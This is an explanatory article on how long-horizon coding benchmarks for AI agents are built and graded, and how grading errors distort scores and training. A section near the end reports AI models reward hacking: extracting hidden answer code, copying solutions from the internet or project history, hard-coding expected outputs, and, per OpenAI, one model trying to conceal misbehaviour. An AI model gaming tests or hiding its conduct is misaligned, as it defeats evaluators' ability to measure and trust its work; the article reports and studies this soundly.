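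The cheaper agent is sometimes less reliable. In one public record from Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed all five attempts at a task at a listed cost of $13.73, while Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed three of five at $4.60. But spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. Claude Sonnet 5 had the most expensive run on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, at $9,600, and scored 12.4%. It often reached the limit on how much text it could produce, and its cost and score partly reflect the Terminal-Bench maintainers' choice not to switch on a setting that might have helped.

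A few thousand dollars is a small expense for a developer checking a finished model. The expense is much larger if the developer also uses scores as a training signal, because training requires far more attempts than one benchmark run.

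## Building a task that takes days

The invoice download is easy to grade because it is small enough for about ten tests to cover nearly everything it should do. If the tester instead asks for the company's whole billing product, built from scratch, the agent could choose any of several databases, divide the code into many files or a few, and arrange the screens in many different ways. Most of these choices would be fine, so the grader has to judge behaviour alone, as in DeepSWE, and check the thousands of things a billing product does.

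*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 20 projects of this size, each estimated to take an expert 40 to 400 hours. In one, the agent writes a Java language server, the program that gives a code editor its warnings and suggestions. The grader for that project runs 68,186 tests, compared with an average of about 55 per task in SnowPR.

Hiding all the tests works less well for a long task than for a short one. The agent could learn what the tests cover only from the instruction, so the tester would have to spell out every detail there. Engineers on real projects also get feedback as they work. SWE-Marathon therefore lets the agent run some tests at any time in most tasks, and reserves stricter ones for the final grade.

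Partial success is hard to score too. After ten hours, an agent may have built a billing product that works except for refunds. Under the all-or-nothing rule of most short benchmarks, the agent scores zero, the same as one that built nothing. If the tester instead gives credit for the share of tests passed, the score depends on how many tests happen to cover refunds.

Checking whether a task works is also slow and expensive. Desai and colleagues say it is hard to judge how difficult such a task is from its description, so they try each one on leading agents, usually three times, and read the logs to see whether the agents failed because the work was hard or because the task was faulty. A single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars and take up to ten hours, so an author who rewrites one ambiguous sentence may wait most of a day to see whether it helped.

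The language server task has 68,186 expected answers, too many to write by hand, so they come from an established language server. The agent's version passes a test when it gives the same answer. A program used this way is called a reference. It makes very long tasks much easier to grade, as long as someone has already built what the agent is supposed to build.

### A Game Boy Advance emulator

Besiroglu helped publish an example of this method in May 2026, five months before he advertised the Polaris jobs. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) describes a benchmark with a single task. The agent writes an emulator, a program that lets another computer run games made for the Game Boy Advance, Nintendo's handheld console of the early 2000s. It starts from scratch in the programming language Rust, and its code must compile to WebAssembly, a format that web browsers can run.

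The authors chose this console because it is deterministic: the same inputs always produce the same result. It has no clock and no other source of randomness. Events that seem random in a game depend only on exactly when the player pressed the buttons. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, sometimes time their presses to get the result they want. The authors left out a few games whose cartridges contained extra hardware that would make the results unpredictable, such as the sunlight sensor in *Boktai*.

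The grader runs replay, procedural and audio tests. The replay tests use recorded sequences of button presses, such as those needed to get through a game's first few levels. The grader feeds each recording to the agent's emulator and to Mesen2, an open-source emulator with a reputation for accuracy, and compares the two pictures at every frame. The authors added a way to step Mesen2 forward one frame at a time but did not change its emulation code. The procedural tests run small programs that exercise particular parts of the console's hardware, and the audio tests compare the sound. According to Epoch AI, which republishes results from the benchmark's public leaderboard, the overall score combines all three and gives replay the most weight.

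Replay covers a lot of an emulator's behavior with little test writing. A recording of a few minutes contains thousands of frames, and to draw them correctly the emulator has to get the processor, memory, graphics and timing right together. The method can also penalize small errors heavily. If an emulator registers one button press a frame late, the game may generate a different random number, send an enemy the other way and never match the reference again, although a player would notice nothing wrong. The procedural tests help because they can show that most of the hardware works even when a replay has diverged from the reference. Epoch AI also reports the three section scores separately, so readers can see where an emulator lost points.

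The reference emulator, Mesen2, may also be wrong. Wherever it differs from the real console, an agent that matched the console would lose points. Mesen2 is highly regarded, which makes this less likely.

Yang and colleagues say that GBA Eval is not a complete benchmark and that a model's rank on it may not match its general ability in software engineering. They think a comprehensive benchmark would need many more tasks, including debugging, writing good tests and working in large existing codebases. Building complex software from scratch would be one section, and the emulator could be one task in it.

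They published GBA Eval mainly to answer the potential objection that careful grading is too expensive to be practical. They had argued that public benchmarks are full of badly specified problems and unfair tests, and that models do quite well on similarly complex tasks when graded carefully. GBA Eval shows that three people at a small company could do such grading for one task. It is weaker evidence that anyone could do it for a hundred, because few products are as easy to grade as a console with no clock. They also had a commercial interest in the argument, and their post ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. They describe GBA Eval as analogous to the company's confidential work for AI developers, so it is probably the best public indication of what Besiroglu means by a good task.

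### Rebuilding a program without its code

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with the research non-profit METR, applies the same idea to 25 existing programs, from small command-line utilities to interpreters for programming languages. The agent can run the original program on any input and see the output, and it also gets the documentation and some sample tests. Its copy must produce exactly the same text as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests.

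The original program defines correct behavior, so if it misspells an error message, the copy has to misspell it too. This gives MirrorCode a firmer reference than GBA Eval, which uses Mesen2 in place of the real console. It also creates two obvious shortcuts that Epoch AI had to block. An agent could have its "new" program call the original, so the grader runs the agent's code on a separate machine that doesn't have the original. An agent could also store the right answer for every test it has seen, so an average of 34% of the tests are hidden from it while it works.

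Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to copy gotree, the toolkit for biologists, at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take a human engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that makes the agent about 6 to 49 times as fast. This range is too wide to support much more than the claim that the agent did weeks of work in a day.

Strictly speaking, Opus 4.7 did not solve the task. The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an obscure command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect but counts a task as solved only when every test passes. Both descriptions seem reasonable, since a biologist would probably be happy with the copy and a benchmark needs a clear threshold for success.

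Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that agents produced at least one perfect copy of 17 of the 25 programs in the full set, and a copy scoring over 99% for another four. No agent came close to finishing the remaining four. If one broken edge case counts as failure, the number of unfinished programs rises to eight. The agents had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, but also struggled with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

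Agents might have done some of this from memory, since the target programs are open source. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed.

The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. A model is most likely to remember famous programs, but these may also be bigger and harder to copy, which could hide the benefit of having seen them. Epoch AI has kept three of the 25 programs private, so it can at least check whether later models do much worse on those.

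The benchmark is also expensive. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, whereas many benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per attempt, even for jobs that would take a person weeks. Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Each model attempts every program three times in each of two programming languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada, for a total of 90 attempts. Each attempt is limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days, so the 19-day run would now exceed the time limit.

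### Projects with no complete reference

A reference program is less helpful for grading a product with a graphical interface, because two good chat applications can look different and a grader can't compare them frame by frame. SWE-Marathon includes five such products, among them imitations of Slack, Excel and the payments service Stripe. For four of the five, ordinary tests first check the server. The Slack imitation has 129 tests of its programming interface and three that crash part of the system to see whether it recovers. An AI agent then uses the application as a customer would. The final score is the lower of the server and customer-use scores, so an agent can't make up for an unusable interface with an excellent server.

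Other projects have different measures of success. The agent's C compiler must match gcc, a standard compiler, on 896 tests. Code for graphics chips must give correct results and run within a time limit. Eleven people wrote the 20 tasks, and they had to supply their own working solution to each one to show that it was possible.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at every task, or 1,300 attempts in all. The best combination succeeded 26% of the time, according to the conference talk *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, 2026), though the leaderboard has changed since. With 100 attempts per combination, the standard error on that figure would be about 4 percentage points if the attempts were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

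The team looked more closely at 746 of the failures and found that 141 were crashes before the agent had done anything and 79 were too unclear to classify. In the remaining 526, the most common problem was code that didn't work (42%), followed by running out of time (31%). In nearly all of them, the agent had checked its work poorly, which suggests that better testing before submission might have exposed the fault. However, the team did not tell the agents their time limits. People work differently when they know a deadline is two hours away, so some of the timeouts may be due more to that decision than to the models. FrontierSWE, a similar benchmark, does tell agents how long they have. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists 34 tasks in the September 2026 version, with a budget of 20 hours each.

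Working for longer did not help much. When the team ranked the attempts at each task by how much text the model processed, the fifth that used the least succeeded 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. Some of the extra text came from agents repeating themselves, including one that made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Most of the rest was rereading, because the harness sends the model the full record of its work so far with every new request. The models' own writing made up about 0.5% of the total.

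A tester who wants to know how far an agent got, and how quickly, can score the work while it is still going on. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed research team did this for 134 tasks, 36 of them in software engineering. Agents worked for 12 hours on each. They could submit their work to a hidden judge at any time and receive feedback, and the harness also scored it at regular intervals without telling them. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed a simple curve:

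S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here *t* is the time the agent has spent, S_max is the score that the curve approaches in the long run, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half that score, and β sets how sharply the score rises. The team could use the first 6.5 hours of results to predict the average score for the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point out of 100. A developer could use this to stop long evaluations early and save nearly half the cost. The prediction works only for averages over many tasks, because on a single task an agent may make no progress for hours and then suddenly succeed. A tester looking at one new task would most need to predict that sudden success.

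### How long is a long task?

METR's time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress, is based on how long tasks would take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The agent may finish much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The agent then makes six attempts at each task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates human time to the agent's chance of success. The curve can be written as:

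P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, the curve gives a 67% chance of success on a six-hour task and 33% on a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times in five, is only three hours.

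Individual tasks don't follow the curve closely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly, from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66. The range is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

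If β is again 1, an agent with a horizon of 50 hours should fail two or three of 19 eight-hour tasks, and an agent with a horizon of 500 hours should fail none or perhaps one. Two broken tasks would be enough to make one agent look like the other. Only longer tasks, which the weaker agent would often fail, could separate them. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

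To measure how long people take on a 200-hour task, METR would have to employ several engineers for five weeks each, and some of them would fail. It therefore relies more often on estimates for its longest tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the time horizons to allow for errors in the human times. Counting the people who failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend appears more reliable than any single horizon.

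Even the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also questions METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily after that, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

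A more basic objection applies to GBA Eval and MirrorCode too. METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic grader, and Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks are so unlike real engineering that the chart provides almost no evidence about when AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since rebuilding a 16,000-line toolkit is real engineering by any ordinary standard. But because the reference program is the grader, an agent that copies gotree never has to decide what gotree should do, and such decisions take much of the time on a real project that lasts months.

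METR has started to test this kind of judgement. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which measures models on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker on judgement than on coding. In one exercise, METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, which is close to the job Google is advertising at Polaris. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful.

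## How graders reach the wrong verdict

METR's researchers could read and judge each of the models' evaluation designs, but most benchmarks rely on automatic graders, which sometimes fail good work and sometimes pass bad work. Reducing both errors at once is hard because extra tests that catch more bugs may also reject sound solutions that differ from what the test's author had in mind.

### One test file, two mistakes

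Suppose the company with the invoice download also wants to charge customers who pay late. The instruction asks for a function that takes an invoice's amount and the number of days it is overdue, and returns a fee of 5% once the invoice is 30 days late. One agent writes this:

```python
def late_fee(amount, days_overdue):
    if days_overdue > 30:
        return amount * 0.05
    return 0
```

The code has a bug. The `>` sign means "more than", so a customer who is exactly 30 days late pays no fee. The hidden test checks a $200 invoice at 10 days and at 45 days late, where the correct fees are $0 and $10. The function returns both correctly and passes. A check at exactly 30 days would have caught the mistake.

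Another agent gets the 30-day rule right but names its function `overdue_charge`, which the instruction allows because it doesn't specify a name. The hidden test uses `late_fee`, the name the company's own engineers chose, so it stops with an error. The test file that passed the faulty function has now failed a correct one.

Even careful people can produce this error. The engineers wrote the test to check their own code, and they knew the function's name. The error arose when a benchmark's makers reused the test to grade code by someone who didn't know that name.

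### Good work that fails

One of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified has this fault. It comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code, and its hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name isn't in the task's description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this example and explains how the company came to distrust a benchmark it had helped create. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept the 500 that seemed fair.

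In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit, mentioned earlier, found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that the description left open, as in the pylint case. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The tests for one such task, taken from a change to the mathematics library SymPy, covered all three of the separate problems that the change had fixed, although the description covered only one.

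The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely than most to be faulty. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and it is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted every fix on which a task was based. But the tests that come with a good fix can still reject other good fixes. If no agent could pass the 82 flawed problems fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, which would help explain why progress had slowed.

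OpenAI's way of choosing problems to audit was much better at finding unfair tests than lax ones. If o3's buggy solutions had regularly passed a problem's tests, OpenAI would have counted the problem as solved and left it out of the audit.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro and published the results in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After agents investigated each of these, a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 to be broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose description specified a single space while the hidden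 test required two, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

The engineers counted about a third of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks as broken, yet the best models were passing 80.3% of the benchmark, so they must have been passing many broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that check so little that incomplete work passes. On others, an agent may have guessed a detail the task left out or already known the answer.

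Faulty tasks can distort agents' scores without much changing their ranking. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, describes the audit behind the 28 repaired tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Across 19 agents, the repairs raised scores by as much as 12 points but left the ranking almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order). The old version would still have worked well for choosing between agents, but it understated how much of the work they could do. The faults also made useful work look wasted. On the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the text that agents had processed in attempts originally marked as failed went into work that the repaired tests accept.

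Outsiders have begun to check benchmarks more systematically. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) introduced in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. The possible verdicts are "verified", "flawed" and "not enough information". The reviews should help readers who can't spend weeks inspecting tasks, but Epoch AI also makes benchmarks, so it is judging some of its competitors.

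### Bad work that passes

Someone has to read the code that passed to find out how often tests accept poor work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by five AI models. They decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

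METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, it mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted approval rates were on average 24 points below the benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

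Not all of these rejections mean that the tests gave the wrong verdict. The maintainers gave a main reason for each: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were meant to check behaviour, not code quality, so they were clearly wrong only when they passed a patch that didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The mix of reasons varied by model. GPT-5's patches had more code quality problems than those of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved many more tasks than its predecessor but also produced more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.

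Human graders can also be unreliable. The 68% baseline means that maintainers refused nearly a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. They lacked the automated checks they normally rely on, and the issues were old, which may explain some of the refusals. They still rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many of the refusals were probably about details on which two competent reviewers could disagree.

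METR notes limits to the result. Each agent had one try and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the first review. METR also thinks better prompts could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. METR found some sign that approval rates were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference largely disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best of their time.

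The study also includes a small check of whether the tests rejected correct patches. Maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 issues and found valid ones for only one issue. This need not contradict OpenAI's audit, because one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from under 1% to 18%, and the two organisations asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solution, while METR asked whether a patch that had failed was in fact correct. An agent can fail an unfair test with code that is wrong anyway.

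### Rubrics written by maintainers

Cognition's FrontierCode tries to build the maintainers' judgement into the grader by having them write the weighted rubrics and choose the blockers described earlier. Cognition checks most of the criteria with programs and the rest with a language model.

Several of these checks address faults that ordinary hidden tests handle poorly. When a task has many valid solutions, a language model first adjusts the tests to fit the agent's code. In the late-fee example, it would replace `late_fee` with `overdue_charge` so that the correct function would pass. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that already passes there can't show that the agent's change works. Other checks limit which files an agent may change and how many lines it may add. The language model then judges qualities such as readability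 and whether the code follows the project's conventions.

One of Cognition's examples shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent has to write a function for printing a program's warnings and then use it everywhere. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so an otherwise working solution scores zero, the same as one that does nothing. That seems harsh, because on a real project the maintainer would probably leave a short comment and accept the corrected version the same day.

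Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to get an incomplete solution past the grader and writes a correct solution unlike the reference to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. The author then writes four more solutions of different quality to check that better ones score higher. A Cognition researcher reviews every task.

Cognition puts the improvement from all this at 81%, but it describes that figure in one place as a reduction in false passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as a reduction in errors of both kinds compared with other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't tell which is right because Cognition keeps the tasks private, which may also be why Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

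FrontierCode 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria, and Cognition says many of its tasks test for thoroughness. An agent may be told about a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and it must fix both to pass, as a good engineer would. But the instruction doesn't state that requirement, which is close to what OpenAI called a flaw in SWE-bench Verified. An unstated requirement is fair if a competent person could work it out from the instruction and the surrounding code. In the late-fee example, the agent could not have guessed the function's name, but it might reasonably have been expected to notice that the company's reminder emails calculated the same fee incorrectly.

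Someone has to decide where reasonable inference ends, and METR's maintainers show how much such decisions can vary. A rubric holds all the agents to one maintainer's view, which makes them easier to compare, but another maintainer might disagree with that view. Google lists experience designing rubrics as a preferred qualification for Polaris, and choices like these are much of what makes that work difficult.

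### Language models as judges

A language model acting as a judge can grade things that no ordinary test covers, and it costs far less than an engineer. But its verdicts, like an agent's results, can vary from one run to the next, which adds another source of error. When the judge can also edit the tests, as in FrontierCode, it could loosen them so much that a faulty solution passes.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro allows a rough comparison of agents and engineers, who both checked the same 286 tasks for faults. Their judgements about what was wrong overlapped in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged. The engineers were stricter overall, and they differed most from the agents over tests that cover too little of the requested feature. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents missed more than half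 of these faults, which let incorrect code pass.

GitHub limits how much ReviewBench, its benchmark of AI code review tools, relies on an AI judge's opinion. The benchmark tests each tool on 219 proposed changes from public projects, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). GitHub assembled a list of known problems in those changes using human reviewers, later corrections to the code, analysis programs and AI models. If a tool reports a problem that isn't on the list, an AI judge decides whether it is real. GitHub publishes scores that include these extra findings, but compares tools mainly by recall, the share of the known problems that each tool found.

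This makes the comparison depend less on the judge's taste, but a tool gets no credit for finding a real problem that everyone else missed. GitHub has a competing product, Copilot code review, and treats tests with users as the final measure of whether a change to it has helped.

### Passes the agent did not earn

In the cases so far, the agent was trying to do the job and the grader made the mistake. An agent can also get a high score without doing what the task was meant to require, which is called reward hacking. For example, it might search for the expected answers or write code that works only for the test cases.

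METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest recent measurement of how much this can matter (METR, 2026). METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. It detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness, though it did not publish a percentage. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

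The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as reliable. Leaving out the attempts in which the model took a shortcut removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as failures may be too severe, since the model might also have been able to do the work honestly. The highest estimate is almost certainly wrong. METR judged from the general trend and from other benchmark results OpenAI had shared that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

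Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also try to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that "every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat", as quoted in Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*. Some models searched the internet for solutions or wrote expected answers directly into their code. Each model tried at least once, but the report's statement doesn't show how often cheating affects a typical score. METR adds that the rate probably depends partly on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task, so a rate measured on one benchmark may not hold on another.

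Contamination is the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. It can raise a score even when the agent does nothing wrong. One problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a set of tools for building websites, and its tests require a setting named `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the problem, recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had introduced a setting of that name. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered this too, but the benchmark was meant to measure whether the model could solve the problem, and its result partly reflected what was in the training data.

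GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible to solve fairly. On a 500-problem benchmark, that is 6.2 percentage points, a rough estimate of how much contamination could have added to its score, though some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they remembered. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed some, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that all three models had seen at least some of the material, but not how many problems they would have failed if they hadn't.

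### Keeping the answers out of reach

The simplest defence is to remove the answer from the environment, as Snowflake does by cutting the codebase's history short. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents after finding that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history. The replacement raised GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex from 65 points to 76 and put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, although neither agent had changed.

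An agent with internet access can look up the answer. Cutting the connection prevents that, but it also removes documentation that any engineer would use. According to Epoch AI, FrontierCode 1.1 allows ordinary internet use but scores a run as zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. This approach depends on catching every such visit and on drawing a sensible line between reading about a problem and reading its solution.

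Newly written tasks, such as DeepSWE's, and private tasks both protect against contamination. Developers of public benchmarks can put their files behind a password or add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets AI companies find the files and exclude them from training. A canary string works only if the companies filter for it. New tasks stop protecting against contamination once people publish solutions, so someone has to keep writing more.

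Secrecy makes other errors harder to find. *Every benchmark is broken*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks should be treated like open-source software, where people expect faults at release and anyone can report or fix them. The author also wants conferences to require sample data with every paper on a new benchmark, so that reviewers can audit it, and admits that this would be hostile to private benchmarks. Because the SymPy and pylint tasks were public, outsiders could study them, but models could also memorise them. A company can get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by having people inspect its private tasks, as Cognition does.

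Testers also review transcripts, the records of what an agent did in each run, which can reveal reward hacking that the final code doesn't show. Reading thousands of hours-long runs would take a person a very long time, so AI models do much of the first reading, and they have the same weaknesses as other AI judges. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal misbehaviour, and METR worries that later models with cleaner records may only have become better at avoiding detection.

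### What the errors do to a score

Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks, but the grader fails 10% of the good attempts and passes 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, the grader passes 54 of the 60 good ones and 2 of the 40 bad ones, so the observed score is 56%.

With *s* as the true success rate, *a* as the share of good attempts that fail and *b* as the share of bad attempts that pass, the general rule is:

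observed score = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

With the error rates above, this comes to 0.05 + 0.85*s*. A perfect agent would score 90%, and one that solved nothing would score 5%. A true lead of 10 points would appear as 8.5. A tester who knew both error rates could calculate the true 60% from the measured 56%, but estimating those rates requires people to check a sample of the passes and failures by hand.

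The same grader does different kinds of damage to weak and strong agents.

| True success rate | Observed score | Share of passes that are bad work | Share of failures that are good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 51% | 1% |
| 60% | 56% | 4% | 14% |
| 95% | 86% | under 1% | 67% |

When agents have nearly mastered a benchmark, most of their remaining failures are grading errors. OpenAI found much the same among the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified. On very hard tasks, where agents rarely succeed, about half of the apparent successes are false. Polaris's long tasks may start out this hard, so it would help if its engineers read the first few passing runs closely before reporting that Gemini can do the work.

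These calculations assume that the grader makes the same errors with every agent, which is not true if one agent reward hacks by exploiting weaknesses in the grader. For example, a second agent might truly succeed only 50% of the time but get 30% of its bad attempts past the grader this way. It would get 45 points from good attempts and 15 from bad ones, for a score of 60%, higher than the better agent's 56%.

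## How test tasks train the next model and inform safety decisions

Developers can use the same task, with the same instruction, environment and grader, to evaluate a model or to train one. A weak grader does more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Polaris engineers work on both training data and evaluations, so they will have to worry about weak graders in both.

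### From a score to a training signal

Developers only record a model's scores when testing it, but in reinforcement learning they use scores to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

Suppose Google trains an agent on the late-fee task. The agent attempts it several times from the same starting point, and the grader scores each attempt. Training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in higher-scoring attempts slightly more likely and those in lower-scoring attempts slightly less likely. This repeats over thousands of tasks.

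One widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), judges each attempt against the others at the same task. It gives every attempt an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the scores in the group vary. If 2 of 8 attempts pass and score 1, and the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect.

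If all eight attempts pass, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail. The developer has paid for eight attempts and the model has learned nothing, so the difficulty of a task has to suit the model. With *p* as the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* as the number of attempts, the chance of getting at least one pass and one fail is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

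| Chance of success per attempt | Mixed results in 8 attempts | Mixed results in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 25% | 90% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

More attempts make a very hard task usable, but repeated attempts at long tasks are expensive. Claude Opus 4.7's copy of gotree cost $251, so 64 attempts at that price would cost about $16,000. A developer training its own model would presumably pay less than the list price.

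Partial credit is another way to get mixed scores. Eight unfinished billing products might pass anywhere from 40% to 70% of the tests, and the model can learn from the differences. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of those differences. If seven attempts score 70% and one scores 71%, the last gets +2.65, the same as a single success among seven failures. If an unreliable test produced the extra point, the model learns from noise.

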